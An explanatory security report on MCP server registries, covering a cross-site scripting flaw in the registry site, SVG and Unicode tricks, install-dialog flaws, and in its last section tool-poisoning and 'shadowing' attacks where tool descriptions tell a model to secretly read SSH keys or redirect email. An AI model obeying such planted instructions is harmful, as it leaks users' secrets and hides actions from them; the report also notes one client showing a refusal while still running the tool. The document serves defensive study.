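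But browsers encode only four characters in this situation: `&`, `<`, `>` and the non-breaking space. That is enough between tags, where the page shows the name, version and description, because a quotation mark has no special meaning there. Inside an attribute, a quotation mark ends the value, and the function left it as it was. The finished link therefore looked like this:

```
<a href="https://example.com/tides"data-test=1">
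```

The browser takes the publisher's quotation mark as the end of the address and reads the rest as a second attribute, `data-test`. An attacker would instead write an event handler, an attribute containing code that the browser runs when something happens, such as the pointer moving over the link. In the advisory's demonstration, the visitor must find the listing, expand it and move the pointer over the website link, although the advisory's impact summary treats expanding the listing as enough.

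This kind of mistake is easy to miss in code review because the function worked correctly for most fields, and a reviewer who sees `escapeHtml` around a value will probably assume the value is safe wherever it appears.

The repository link was not vulnerable, because the registry accepted only addresses on github.com followed by two names made of letters, digits, underscores, dots and hyphens. An address matching this pattern could not contain a quotation mark. Strict patterns work well for version numbers, package names and other values with a predictable form. The registry could not have used one as narrow for `websiteUrl`, because publishers' home pages are on many different domains.

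### Why the content security policy did not help

The registry's site also had a content security policy, a set of rules that a site sends with its pages to tell the browser which scripts it may run. If the encoding fails and an attacker's code ends up in the page, the policy can still stop the browser from running it.

The registry's policy allowed scripts from the registry's own address and from one outside supplier of page-styling code. It also contained the setting `'unsafe-inline'`, which allows code written directly into the page, including event handlers. A browser cannot tell a handler that the site's programmers wrote from one that a publisher inserted, so under this setting it runs both. Removing the setting alone would also have blocked the site's own scripts, including `escapeHtml`, because they were written into the page file.

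Another rule in the policy let scripts on the page connect to any internet address, so an attacker's script could send out any data it found.

### What the script could do, and why the flaw scored medium

Browsers separate websites by origin, which is roughly the first part of the address. Any script running on registry.modelcontextprotocol.io, no matter who wrote it, can read and change anything the registry's own pages have saved in the visitor's browser.

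The page saved the address of the registry it read from on the visitor's machine, and visitors could choose a "Custom" address. According to the advisory, an injected script could change this setting to the address of the attacker's server. On later visits, the page would show listings chosen by the attacker under the official web address. Deleting the malicious record from the registry would not undo the change to the visitor's saved setting. The script could also display a fake sign-in screen on the real site and collect publishing tokens from anyone who used it.

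NVD's *CVE-2026-44429 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists GitHub's score of 5.1 out of 10 on version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). GitLab's *CVE-2026-44429* (2026) gives 5.4 on version 3.1. Both count as medium. The attack was easy, since it worked over the internet and needed only an ordinary account, but the score stayed down because a visitor had to take part, if only by browsing normally, and the scorers judged the harm to be small. NixOS's *MCP Registry* lists the ratings behind the 5.1, which assume no effect on the registry's server and a low effect on the visitor's side.

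The newer of the two scores includes no loss of confidentiality, while the older one includes a small loss. The older score fits the advisory better, because the script could read the saved settings.

Medium still seems a fair rating for this site. The advisory describes tricking visitors into giving up tokens rather than taking tokens already in the page, which suggests that an ordinary visitor had no signed-in session to steal. The same flaw would be much more serious on a site where publishers sign in to manage their listings.

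Other organisations also run the registry's software, and their copies had the same page. OSV's *CVE-2026-44429* (2026) lists every release from 0.0.1 to 1.7.6 as affected. Some of these may have been safe, because the entry does not identify the version that introduced the flaw and so includes every release up to 1.7.6 by default. On a copy that allows anonymous publishing, the attacker would not need an account.

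### Comparing the four remedies

According to the advisory, any one of its four proposed remedies would stop the attack it demonstrates. The remedies differ in what else they protect.

| Remedy | What it protects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Encode quotation marks, apostrophes, backticks and equals signs as well | Every field that passes through the function | Any field that a programmer forgets to pass through it |
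| Set the link's address through the browser's own interface | Every attribute set this way | Parts of the page that scripts still assemble as strings |
| Reject such characters on arrival, or store the address in normalised form | `websiteUrl`, in new records | Old records and all other fields |
| Remove `'unsafe-inline'` from the policy | The whole page, against inline scripts | Injected attributes that do harm without a script |

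The first remedy is to correct the function. The test link would then contain `&quot;` instead of the bare quote, and the browser would read the whole value as one address.

In the second approach, the page's script creates an empty link and sets its address with the browser function `setAttribute`. The browser never parses the address as HTML, so no character in it can end the value early. This is the better choice for new pages because nobody has to maintain a correct list of dangerous characters. Many current tools for building websites work this way unless a programmer deliberately bypasses them.

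Corgea describes the third remedy as the smallest change to the server, with an immediate effect on new submissions. The registry can refuse an address with a bare quote, or rewrite the address in standard form before storing it, which turns the quote into `%22`. The advisory describes this conversion only for the path, the part of the address before any question mark, so an operator who relies on it should also test a quote after the question mark. Unlike the display remedies, cleaning addresses on arrival can also protect other sites that show the same field with their own code. But the operator also has to clean the records already in the database.

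Removing `'unsafe-inline'` takes more work, because the programmers must first move the page's own scripts into separate files. It would have blocked the event handler even if nobody had noticed the faulty function. But an attacker could still add attributes that change how the link looks, for example by enlarging it until a click almost anywhere on the page opens the attacker's site.

The maintainers fixed the flaw in version 1.7.7. The public advisories link to the code change but do not describe which remedy it uses. An operator can find out by submitting the test value to a private copy of the new version. If the copy rejects the value or stores `%22`, the new version applies the fix when it receives a record, and records from before the upgrade may still be dangerous to display elsewhere. If the copy stores the bare quote and the page shows a single intact link, it applies the fix when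 it displays the record.

A registry operator should use both validation and encoding, because they deal with different problems. Validation can check where a link leads, while encoding ensures that the browser reads the address only as a link. Some link addresses begin with `javascript:` instead of `https:` and contain code that runs when someone clicks. Even perfect encoding preserves such an address, so the code still runs. The official registry prevents this by requiring `https`.

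Encoding everything once, on arrival, and storing the result does not work, because the registry also supplies records to programs that do not display them as web pages. Those programs would show `&quot;` in a description instead of a quotation mark. The right encoding also varies within a single page.

### Publisher text in unexpected places

A flaw in OpenClaw shows that text encoded for JavaScript can still be unsafe inside an HTML page. According to OSV's *GHSA-37gc-85xm-2ww6*, the agent's control page inserted the assistant's name and picture into a script within the page, using `JSON.stringify`, the usual function for turning a value into JavaScript text. The function handles quotation marks correctly, but a browser looks for the tag that closes a script before it interprets the script's contents. A name containing that tag would end the script early, and the browser would read the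 rest of the name as HTML.

The danger to OpenClaw's users was limited because the page is meant for use on the owner's own computer, and someone with administrative access would have had to set the assistant's name to a malicious value. OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.2.15. A registry website could easily make the same mistake with strangers' text, since many sites put data in a script at the top of the page to load faster. It is safer for the script to request the record separately, or for the server to also encode `<` inside the data.

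In early 2026, the official registry began letting publishers mark their own servers as deprecated or deleted and attach a message of up to 500 characters, for instance to recommend a replacement. The notes on GitCode show that the registry returns this message in the outer `_meta` block, next to the dates and status it maintains itself. A programmer who treats that whole block as the registry's own data may display the message without encoding it. The message also needs a label showing that the publisher wrote it, or users may mistake a publisher's recommendation for the registry's.

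### Markdown and links

Skill registries, and server catalogues that show a project's README file, display texts much longer than a 100-character description. Authors usually write these texts in Markdown, where asterisks produce bold type and brackets produce links. The website converts the Markdown into HTML. It cannot encode every special character in that HTML, because visitors would then see the HTML tags instead of the formatting.

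Standard Markdown also allows authors to include HTML directly. An operator should switch this off in the converter and then pass the converted page through a sanitiser, a program that keeps only the tags and attributes on a permitted list. The sanitiser has to run after the conversion because the conversion creates links and tags that were not recognisable in the source. Nothing should alter the sanitiser's output. A permitted list is safer than a forbidden one because browsers gain new features, and a forbidden list soon misses some of them.

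Most listings need no link scheme other than `https`. The site should parse each address, check the scheme of the parsed version and display that same version. Browsers remove tabs and line breaks from an address before using it, so a filter that checks the raw text can approve one address while the browser opens another. The advisory for the registry lists tabs and line breaks among the characters to reject in `websiteUrl`.

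These measures don't make a link's destination trustworthy. Markdown lets an author put any label on any link, so a link labeled "official documentation" may lead anywhere. Showing the destination's domain beside the label helps a careful reader a little.

Even the domain can mislead if the registry's own site redirects visitors elsewhere. releasealert.dev's *modelcontextprotocol/registry* lists such a flaw, an open redirect, in versions 1.1.0 to 1.7.4 of the registry software, and version 1.7.5 fixed it. The server removed the final slash from an address and redirected the visitor to the result, which was a different website if the address was specially formed. A publisher or a spammer could therefore circulate a link that began with the official registry's domain but led to a site of their choosing.

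### Images and SVG icons

A record's `icons` field contains image URLs, and Markdown text can include images too. If the registry's page loads these images from the publisher's server, that server receives every visitor's IP address and the time of the visit. The publisher can also replace an image after a reviewer has approved it, perhaps with a copy of a well-known company's logo.

A registry can avoid both problems by downloading each picture once and serving its own copy. The downloading program needs the same isolation from the internal network as the program that fetches key files. The operator also has to be careful with one image format.

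SVG files describe a picture as a set of shapes, written in a language closely related to HTML, and they can contain scripts. Whether a script runs depends on how the browser opens the file. The programmer Simon Willison had an AI model build a test page with an SVG file that contained a script. The browser ignored the script when the page displayed the file as an ordinary image, but ran it when he opened the file by itself in a new tab.

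An operator who tests only the page that displays the icon will therefore see no problem. But the file can also be opened at its own address, and if that address is on the registry's domain, a script in the file can do whatever the script in the `websiteUrl` attack can. Copying icons to the registry's domain to protect visitors' privacy can create this problem. While an icon stays on the publisher's server, its script can run only on the publisher's origin.

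In early 2026 a security researcher who posts as theonejvo demonstrated the problem on ClawHub, then at clawdhub.com, using a skill preserved in Playbooks' *dont-click-this*. The skill's README linked to an SVG file in the same skill, which ClawHub served from its own domain. According to the researcher, anyone who clicked the link while signed in could have had their session tokens stolen, and a malicious version could have published altered skills in the victim's name. ClawKit describes a second demonstration skill, in which a script in a file called `icon.svg` read the data that ClawHub's site had saved in the browser.

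The list of possible damage is the researcher's own, but the mechanism matches what Willison saw. It also illustrates why such an attack can do more damage on a site where users are signed in than it could on the official registry. A filter on link schemes would not have helped, because the link in the README was an ordinary `https` link to ClawHub itself.

Some sites restrict SVG files in one upload route but not in another. An advisory on GitLab describes a web application that accepted only PNG, JPEG, GIF or WebP files as profile pictures. The application did not apply this check when a user signed in through an outside account and it imported the picture from there. An attacker could therefore import an SVG file, which the application served under whatever file type the attacker had declared. Anyone who opened the picture's address directly while signed in could lose their account. A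 registry has the same gap if it checks icons uploaded through its form but skips those submitted through its API or those in records imported from elsewhere.

Cleaning SVG files is possible but easy to get wrong. Springfield, the system behind firefox.com and other Mozilla sites, put each uploaded SVG through three checks, the last of which rewrote hostile content. *Bypassing a 3 layer SVG sanitizer* describes how a `javascript:` link still ran. The third check produced a clean file, but the system never saved it, so visitors received the original. Only a test of the file that visitors download would have revealed the fault, because the cleaning function itself worked. The risk was limited because only Mozilla's own editors could upload files.

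The simplest policy for a registry is to refuse SVG icons or convert them to PNG, which cannot contain scripts. Icons are small, so they lose little in the conversion. A skill registry that has to keep a skill's SVG files can serve them from a separate domain that holds no sign-in data and tell the browser to download them instead of opening them. The server should determine each file's type itself and never repeat the type the publisher declared. Clients that display icons need similar care, and the risk there may be greater. In *MCP SVG Icon Injection*, Belt describes how an icon can lead to commands running on the user's machine.

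### Invisible and direction-changing characters

Some Unicode characters are invisible. Zero-width characters take up no space, so two different names can look identical. Other invisible characters control text direction for languages written from right to left, such as Arabic and Hebrew. One of these characters, the right-to-left override, makes the browser display the text after it backwards, so a title made up of the override followed by `sedit` appears as "tides".

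Output encoding does not prevent this, because these characters are legitimate text and the browser displays them as intended. An override can also reverse or misplace text that the site itself prints on the same line, such as a namespace or a "verified" label.

A registry can restrict names and package identifiers to basic letters, digits and a few punctuation marks. Titles and descriptions need a wider range of characters. Persian spelling uses one zero-width character, and many emoji use another to join their parts, so banning all zero-width characters would damage honest listings. A workable rule is to reject directional override characters, which ordinary descriptions don't need, and to enclose each publisher field in HTML's `<bdi>` element, which confines any change of text direction to that field. Hidden characters can also conceal text from people while leaving it readable to language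 models, which is a reason to apply the rule when a record arrives as well as when the website displays it.

### Tests to run before a release

These tests use harmless values and should run on a private copy of the registry. They need a real browser because the `websiteUrl` flaw arose from how browsers encode and read HTML. The tester should submit the values through the API, since an attacker can skip the web form, and then open every page that shows the record, including the screens where staff review reported listings. A script on those screens would run with the reviewer's permissions.

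| What to submit or try | Result that passes |
|---|---|
| `"data-test=1` and `'data-test=1` in every field that publishers write, including status messages, and in link addresses both before and after a question mark | The registry refuses the value, or no element on the page has an attribute called `data-test` |
| `<b>test</b>` in the name, title and description | The registry refuses it, or the tags appear on the screen as typed |
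| A link that begins with `ftp:` | The registry refuses it or shows it as plain text |
| A README with a picture stored on a server that the tester controls | The server receives no request from the visitor's browser |
| An SVG file with a script that changes the picture's colour, opened at its own address | The colour stays the same, or the browser downloads the file |
| A title that begins with the right-to-left override | The registry refuses it, or the text beside it reads normally |
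| An event handler, added to the test page by the tester, that writes one word to the browser's log | The browser blocks it and reports a breach of the policy |
| A record with a quote in its address, placed directly in the database as if it predated the current checks | The page shows one intact link |

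## How records are copied to other catalogues and installed in clients

Those tests cover the registry's own pages, which most users of the tide server will never open. They will find the server in an aggregator's catalogue or in a gallery inside their AI application. The operator of that catalogue or gallery uses a copy of the developer's record to build both the listing and the command that installs the server.

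### How an aggregator collects records

An aggregator reads the official registry through its open interface, one page at a time. Each reply includes a cursor, a marker that the aggregator sends back to get the next page. The Model Context Protocol guide for aggregators shows a cursor made of a server's name and version, which suggests that each version is a separate entry. If so, copying all 72,606 version records that Kraishan counted in August 2026 would have taken 727 requests at 100 entries per page.

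After that, the aggregator sends a request roughly every hour with the filter `updated_since` and a time, and the registry returns only the entries updated since that time. According to the guide, aggregators should keep the results in their own database, because the registry doesn't guarantee that it will stay online or preserve its data. BobDickinson, in *Improving the quality of server entries published to the Official MCP Registry*, describes a catalogue that collects records once a day. Catalogues may therefore show different versions of a listing at the same time, or still show one that the registry has withdrawn.

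The filter can also leave old mistakes in aggregators' copies. A published version's text is normally fixed and only its status can change, so publishers correct errors by releasing a new version. If the registry's operator instead cleans a dangerous value directly in the database and the entry's update time stays the same, aggregators that rely on the filter will never collect the clean value. The operator has to change the update time as well, or ask every aggregator to copy everything again.

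Updates also reach catalogues that choose which servers to list. GitHub tells publishers that downstream registries, including its own, pick up their updates automatically. If so, a person decides whether a server enters GitHub's catalogue, but nobody has to approve the description or start-up arguments in the next version.

Some catalogues add text that the registry never contained. Drio, for example, lists a server's tools when the server's remote address provides them. This list comes directly from the publisher's machine, so the registry's limits on length and format do not apply to it.

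### Why fixing one website leaves the copies exposed

Aggregators receive records as structured data and display them with their own code. If a registry fixed CVE-2026-44429 only on its own page, it would still send the double quote to every aggregator, and each one would have to encode it correctly.

Many such pages need to be correct. Tang and colleagues had to write a separate collector for each source because some marketplaces offer an API and others only web pages, each with its own structure. A value that is harmless on one of these sites can break another.

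An injected script can do more damage in a client than on a website. Some clients are built from web pages and use a helper program, called a proxy, to start local servers. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance describes how a script injected into such a client could steal the proxy's access token and use it to run commands on the user's machine. If the client's gallery displayed a title supplied by a publisher without encoding it, the attack could begin before the user had installed anything.

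### Keeping track of who wrote what

A subregistry can add data to a record's `_meta` field. The example in the official guide contains a user rating of 4.5, 12,345 downloads and a security scan that found no vulnerabilities. The guide recommends storing this data under a key based on the subregistry's domain, such as `com.example.subregistry/custom`. The publisher's free-form block is in the same field under another key. A client that ignores the keys cannot tell whether a clean scan result was added by the subregistry or claimed by the publisher.

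The official registry drops anything a publisher puts under another key, so nobody can forge a scan result by submitting it there under an aggregator's key. A catalogue that also takes submissions directly has to remove such keys itself before adding its own data. If it combines several registries, it also has to store which one each record came from, because two registries may use the same name for different servers.

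Catalogues can also misrepresent the registry's own data. In October 2025, Portel's *MCP Registry Security Analysis* found that every entry it examined had the status "active", which means only that nobody has deprecated or deleted the entry. The analysis warned that this status is not a sign of trust, but users can easily mistake it for the result of a check when a catalogue page shows it next to an install command.

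Enterprise DNA handles this better. Its catalogue gives the source of each checked figure and omits unconfirmed ones. Next to one server's installation command, Enterprise DNA states that it has not run the install. The dates are useful even on this page, because the written summary gives the project 38 GitHub stars and the checked figures give 39.

In *Initial demo version*, Helming proposes that several software vendors record their own approvals in one shared registry, which the Eclipse Foundation, an open-source organisation, could host. Users could then filter servers by the vendor that approved them. This is only a concept demonstration, but it avoids anonymous "verified" badges, which don't show who verified what.

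### A research listing in three catalogues

In early 2026, the official registry listed a server called `open-registry-poc` (for "proof of concept") under the GitHub account NOTTIBOY137. Its description identified it as security research on unvetted listings. Drio's *open-registry-poc MCP server* gives the official registry as its source and 3 February 2026 as the date last updated. Drio evidently copied the record routinely, without a separate submission.

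Drio used the record to generate a block of settings for Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop assistant, and told users to add it to the application's configuration file and restart. It offered similar instructions for Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and VS Code. Drio had not examined the server closely, since it marked the tools, licence and programming language as "Not captured".

Drio's generated command also omitted the npm package's version, which the record listed as 1.0.0, so npm would supply whichever version the publisher had made the default that day. The command used npx, npm's tool for downloading and running a package in one step, with the `-y` option, which skips the confirmation prompt before downloading.

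Two other catalogues presented the same record differently. MCP Playground's *open-registry-poc MCP Server* is labelled "Official", which probably refers to the record's source, though a visitor could take it as an endorsement. It also presents the GitHub address as a hosted server that users can paste into any client, but that address leads to source code.

The *Open Registry Poc* listing on Claude Code Marketplaces has an "Editor's Note" that correctly identifies it as a demonstration and advises readers to skip it, but a ready-made install command appears below the note.

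The note was probably right because the publisher was honest. On another listing, Claude Code Marketplaces' *Mcp Server Registration*, the note opens with a statement that it is based on the placeholder description provided. An attacker who described a hostile server as a source of tide times might well get a favourable note that describes it the same way.

None of the three catalogues reports any harm from the package. The demonstration shows only that a stranger's record could become an install command on several sites without anyone reviewing the software. Model Context Protocol's *Terms of Service* (2025) forbids malware in the registry, even for research, so anyone repeating the test there has to use a harmless package.

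### From a record to a running program

When a user installs the tide server from a gallery in their client, the installation should go like this:

1. The client reads the package's type, name and version from the record, along with its arguments and environment variables.
2. It builds a form from those fields, with a blank for `TIDES_API_KEY`.
3. It combines the record and the user's answers into a settings entry.
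4. It shows the user the resulting command and asks for permission to run it.
5. It starts the program. As *Exposed by Design* (2026) explains, a local server runs as a child process of the client, under the user's own identity, and inherits access to the user's files and environment variables.

The settings entry from the third step would look like this:

```json
"tides": {
  "command": "npx",
  "args": ["-y", "harbourlight-tides@1.0.0"],
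  "env": { "TIDES_API_KEY": "the user's key" }
}
```

The entry for a remote server needs only a web address. No new program starts on the user's machine unless the client needs a connector to reach the server.

The second step often failed in the registry's first months. BobDickinson built a client interface that generated forms from the records, and found that about half of the servers supplied no configuration. About a third of the rest, or roughly one server in six overall, produced a working form and valid settings. The same error appeared in 128 remote entries, which had a fixed login header and nowhere for the user to enter a token.

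A form that doesn't work is partly a security problem, because users then go to the project's README and copy sample settings until something runs. The registry has checked none of that text. Pasting settings into a file may also bypass the fourth step, because the official rules on confirmation dialogs apply only to one-click installation.

Web pages can offer one-click installation through an install link, which begins with a prefix such as `cursor://` instead of `https://`. The operating system passes the link to the matching application. A Cursor link contains the server's name and the entire command, encoded in a form that people cannot easily read. Anyone can write such a link and email it without publishing a record. According to the survey in Adversa AI's *The Cursor deeplink vulnerability* (2026), Windsurf's link contains only a server's name, which the client looks up in a curated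 registry. This design is safer because the sender cannot change the command.

### What the confirmation dialog leaves out

*MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025), now a final MCP standard, sets the rules for these dialogs. Before a one-click installation, a client must show the exact command and all its arguments in full, and warn that running it may be dangerous. The user must actively approve the installation and be able to cancel it. The proposal, dated 22 July 2025, mentions that Cursor already had a consent dialog.

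Cursor's dialog did not show the command's arguments. Debian's *CVE-2025-54133* explains that a user could click a malicious link, read the dialog carefully, approve it and still run a command they had not seen in full. With a launcher such as npx, the hidden arguments determine which package to download. The notice oddly lists the affected versions as 1.17 through 1.2, and version 1.3 fixed the flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54133* (2025) gives 2 August as its publication date and rates the flaw as medium severity.

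A second flaw followed in November. OSV's *CVE-2025-64106* (2025) describes how, in Cursor versions up to 1.7.28, a specially written link could bypass the normal warning and hide the command, though the user still had to accept the server.

In July 2026, the security company Adversa AI reported another problem. Cursor's dialog now showed the arguments, but in a single-line text box. An attacker could start with a harmless word and add enough blank space to push the real command past the right edge, so the user would see only the harmless word and approve. Adversa AI also hid an install link inside a link that appeared to open a code review, so that the dialog came up during a familiar task.

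Cursor closed both reports as duplicates and traced the hidden-text issue to an internal report dated 27 April. The attack still worked in version 3.9.8 on 15 July, when Adversa AI published its findings. Adversa AI proposes wrapping the text so that the whole command is visible and making long runs of blank space obvious.

Adversa AI calls the added risk from any one link modest, because the victim has to click twice and attackers already have other ways to trick people. Its concern is how much an attacker can get from a developer's machine when the trick works, including source code, cloud passwords and access to the systems that release software.

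Even a complete dialog doesn't show what a package does. For the tide server, it would show only the exact command, `npx -y harbourlight-tides@1.0.0`. The official guidance therefore recommends, but does not require, that clients start local servers in a sandbox, a restricted environment with little access to files or the network. A sandbox would protect users better than another warning because it limits the harm even when they approve a command by mistake.

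### When the harmful value arrives after approval

Some clients can only start local programs, so their users reach remote servers through a connector called mcp-remote. When a remote server requires a login, it sends mcp-remote a web address to open in the user's browser. JFrog's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025) reports that a hostile server could send an address written to make the user's machine run a command. The flaw, CVE-2025-6514, affected mcp-remote versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15. JFrog published it on 9 July 2025 and rated it critical, at 9.6 out of 10.

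Checking the registry record would not have found this, because the record contains the server's ordinary address and the client receives the harmful one only after the user agrees to connect. The official guidance now requires clients to accept only web addresses for logins, normally `https`, and forbids opening them through a shell, the program that interprets typed commands.

| Flaw | Affected versions | What the user could miss | Fix |
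|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-54133 | Cursor 1.17 through 1.2 | All the arguments | Version 1.3 |
| CVE-2025-64106 | Cursor up to 1.7.28 | The usual warning and the command | Versions after 1.7.28 |
| Hidden end of a long command | Cursor 3.4.20 and 3.9.8, as tested by Adversa AI | Everything beyond the edge of the text box | None by 15 July 2026 |
| CVE-2025-6514 | mcp-remote 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 | A command inside the server's login address | Versions after 0.1.15 |

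Some catalogues let visitors try a server in the browser. MCP Playground, for example, offers to connect listed servers to more than 30 AI models without installation. If a catalogue's own machines make the connection, a hostile server can give them a login address inside the catalogue's internal network. This is the same server-side request forgery that affected the registry's domain check. The guidance recommends blocking private addresses, checking every redirect and sending such requests through a filtering proxy.

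### What a registry can do for its copies

A registry cannot repair other people's software, but it can supply data that is harder to misuse.

The official format stores each start-up argument as a separate item. If a client passes that list directly to a program, the characters `&&` inside an argument are ordinary text. If the client joins the items into one line and passes it to a shell, `&&` can start a second command. Aggregators should keep the items separate in the settings they generate, and quote each one if they display a single line for copying.

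Separate arguments can still be dangerous. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* lists a flaw in Upsonic, a framework for building agents, that let attackers bypass a list of permitted commands through the arguments to npx and npm (CVE-2026-30625). Arguments to a launcher such as npx need stricter limits than arguments to the server, because they can change which program runs or, with Docker, which of the user's folders the program can open.

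A registry that already normalises web addresses can also reject tabs, line breaks and other control characters in arguments. This wouldn't have stopped Adversa AI's attack, which used a link rather than a registry record, but it would stop publishers from using the same trick through the registry against any client whose dialog has a narrow text box.

The registry should document who writes each field and move publishers' status messages out of the block that holds the registry's own data.

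**Test records.** A registry can publish a set of harmless but awkward records for aggregators and client developers to import. They should be in a separate test registry, so that real users never see them and the entries do not conflict with the live registry's ban on misleading submissions. BobDickinson's configuration tester already does part of this for publishers, by showing the form and the settings that their record would produce. The test set could include these cases:

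| Test record | What a correct copy does |
|---|---|
| An argument containing `one && two` | Passes it to the program as one argument |
| A very long argument that ends in the word END | Shows END in the dialog before the user approves |
| Version 1.0.0 of a package whose newest version is 1.1.0 | Installs 1.0.0 |
| A publisher's block that reports a clean security scan | Omits it or labels it as the publisher's claim |
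| A record whose status changes to "deprecated" | Shows the new status after the next scheduled update |

The registry's terms allow an aggregator to say that its data comes from the Official MCP Registry, but not to suggest that the registry endorses it. The terms could also require aggregators to encode every field, preserve versions and arguments, name the source of each record and provide a contact for security reports. Enforcement would be weak because publishers place their metadata in the public domain, and anyone can take it from another copy. Publishing the requirements as a checklist would still help aggregators that want to handle the data properly, because they wouldn't have to work out the list themselves.

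### Who is responsible for checking

In Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*, the maintainers of the official registry tell users of its data to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". They remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that do not work, but leave buggy servers and those with known security vulnerabilities. Model Context Protocol (2025) explained at launch that community members can report bad entries, which the maintainers then remove.

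This makes sense because a small group of maintainers could not carefully review several hundred new servers a day. Users also need different standards, since a bank may want ten approved servers while a hobbyist wants to try everything. With one open registry, developers publish once and each catalogue makes its own selection.

The objection is that this selection often doesn't happen. OX Security submitted a proof-of-concept malicious server to 11 marketplaces, and nine accepted it. Its paper *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* says that there was no review and that only GitHub's managed registry blocked the server, but doesn't explain what happened at the remaining marketplace. OX Security sells products for this problem, but its result is consistent with the research listing's passage through three catalogues. According to Rostamzadeh and colleagues, once a registry admits a malicious component,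 downstream software can work exactly as designed and still produce an unsafe result.

OX Security and Anthropic had a related dispute over who must make commands safe. Anthropic's software kits let developers start a local server with any command they supply. OX Security found products that passed text from outsiders into that command, and asked Anthropic to make the kits accept only commands on a permitted list or programs declared in a manifest. Anthropic declined, saying the behaviour was expected and developers were responsible for checking their input. According to *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, Anthropic's strongest technical argument was that filtering would either break the connection method or move the harmful instruction one layer down.

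Some evidence supports Anthropic's argument. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* describes how OX Security bypassed the protections in Flowise, a tool for building AI applications that permitted only specific commands and filtered its input. A similar filter in Anthropic's kits might have failed too, but this is also a reason to doubt that thousands of developers will each write a better one. A manifest would limit what can run, but one written by the publisher deserves no more trust than a registry record.

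It seems best to assign each check to whoever has the information to do it. The registry can check which account submitted the record, and the aggregator can check how it generated the page and the command. Only the client can check the final command, after the user has filled in the blanks, and an install link can reach the client without passing through any registry. The client therefore needs its own dialog and sandbox even if every registry reviews its listings.

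An open registry is defensible on these terms, as long as copies of its records don't look checked when nobody has checked them. A shared field could record who examined a version, when, and what they examined. It should default to "none", and aggregators should show that value next to the install button.

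## What happens when a model reads the metadata

When a user of the tide server asks a question, the client sends the model one long text containing the client's instructions, the tool descriptions of every connected server and the conversation so far. Li and Gao found that the four clients they studied generally run whatever tool the model names in its reply. These clients rarely check the tool or its inputs, apart from asking the user to confirm.

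### Why a model cannot simply ignore instructions

The model receives the publisher's text and the client's text in the same input. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, note that MCP sets no length limit for a tool description and has no label for how far to trust it. They read the code of eleven frameworks that developers use to build agents and found that all of them copy the description into the model's input without checking it.

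A model can't protect itself by ignoring every instruction in a tool description, because legitimate descriptions contain instructions too. Some of the well-known public servers that Shaikh and Montaruli examined direct the model to a different tool for certain jobs. For *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,856 tool descriptions from 100 servers. About 28% set conditions for using the tool, and another 7% gave security guidance. They propose adding more such guidance so that the model avoids passing dangerous input to a flawed tool. With their full system, which also has the model review its own tool calls, 0.13% of test attacks succeeded. Their defence, like the attack, relies on models acting on what they read in a description.

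Checks that work for software don't help much against harmful descriptions. *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that engineers can verify a program's signature or run it in a sandbox, whereas a harmful description does its damage through its meaning. A signature on a description shows who signed it and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the text is safe to follow.

How much a registry operator can do depends on how the text reaches the model. The operator of the official registry holds the records that agents read when they search, but it sees tool descriptions only if it starts or connects to the server.

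Skill files are instructions by design, so a check for "instructions to the model" would flag every skill in the catalogue. A reviewer instead has to judge whether the instructions fit the skill's stated purpose. For example, a skill about tides has no reason to open the user's password files.

### The demonstration of April 2025

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) introduced the term "tool poisoning" for placing instructions to the model in a tool's description, where the model reads them but the user usually does not. Invariant Labs, which makes security tools for AI agents, tested the attack on Cursor with a tool that adds two numbers.

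The tool's description also instructed the model to read two sensitive files and pass their contents in an extra input without telling the user. The files were the user's MCP settings, which often include passwords for other services, and a private key for logging in to remote machines. The model complied. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog did not show the full input, so the user could not see the key.

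In a second test, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server that could send email and a hostile one that could add numbers. The hostile tool's description contained a false rule about how the email tool worked. The agent then sent every message to the attacker's address, even when the user had named someone else. Invariant Labs calls this variant "shadowing" because one tool's text alters the use of another.

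In a shadowing attack, the user never has to run the hostile tool, and the activity log shows only calls to the trusted one. The attacker uses permissions that the user gave to a different server. A registry reviewer who tests each server alone won't see the harm.

### Experiments on the models of 2025

Li and Gao tried both attacks on Cursor, Windsurf, Cline and Claude Desktop, using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Desktop offered only Claude Sonnet 4, so there were ten combinations of client and model. They ran each test five times per combination. Some tests put the instructions in the tool's description, and others in an error message the tool returned. The table gives totals across all ten combinations.

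| Attacker's aim | Instructions in the description | Instructions in an error message |
|---|---|---|
| Use the client's own tools, for example to read a file | 42 of 50 runs | 48 of 50 runs |
| Obtain the client's instructions, tool list or conversation | 41 of 50 runs | 47 of 50 runs |
| Use another server's tools | 30 of 50 runs | 37 of 50 runs |

GPT-4o was the hardest to steer. Gemini 2.5 Pro's visible reasoning sometimes described an instruction as abnormal, but the model followed it anyway. Shadowing also worked in most combinations. Only Claude Desktop blocked any calls, and it sometimes displayed its refusal message but still ran the tool.

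Five runs can show that an attack is possible but are too few to establish a reliable rate, and Li and Gao don't claim otherwise. Their error-message results also show that screening by a registry has limits, because an operator can read every description without seeing what the tools will return.

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measured success rates on a larger scale. The researchers took 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers and wrote 1,348 test cases with help from AI models. In each case, the model received an ordinary request and a poisoned tool description alongside the server's genuine tools. An attack counted as successful only if the model tried to misuse a genuine tool. If the model called the poisoned tool itself, the attack counted as a failure.

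The attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average across 20 model settings, ranging from 5.1% for one setting of Alibaba's Qwen3 to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at less than 3%.

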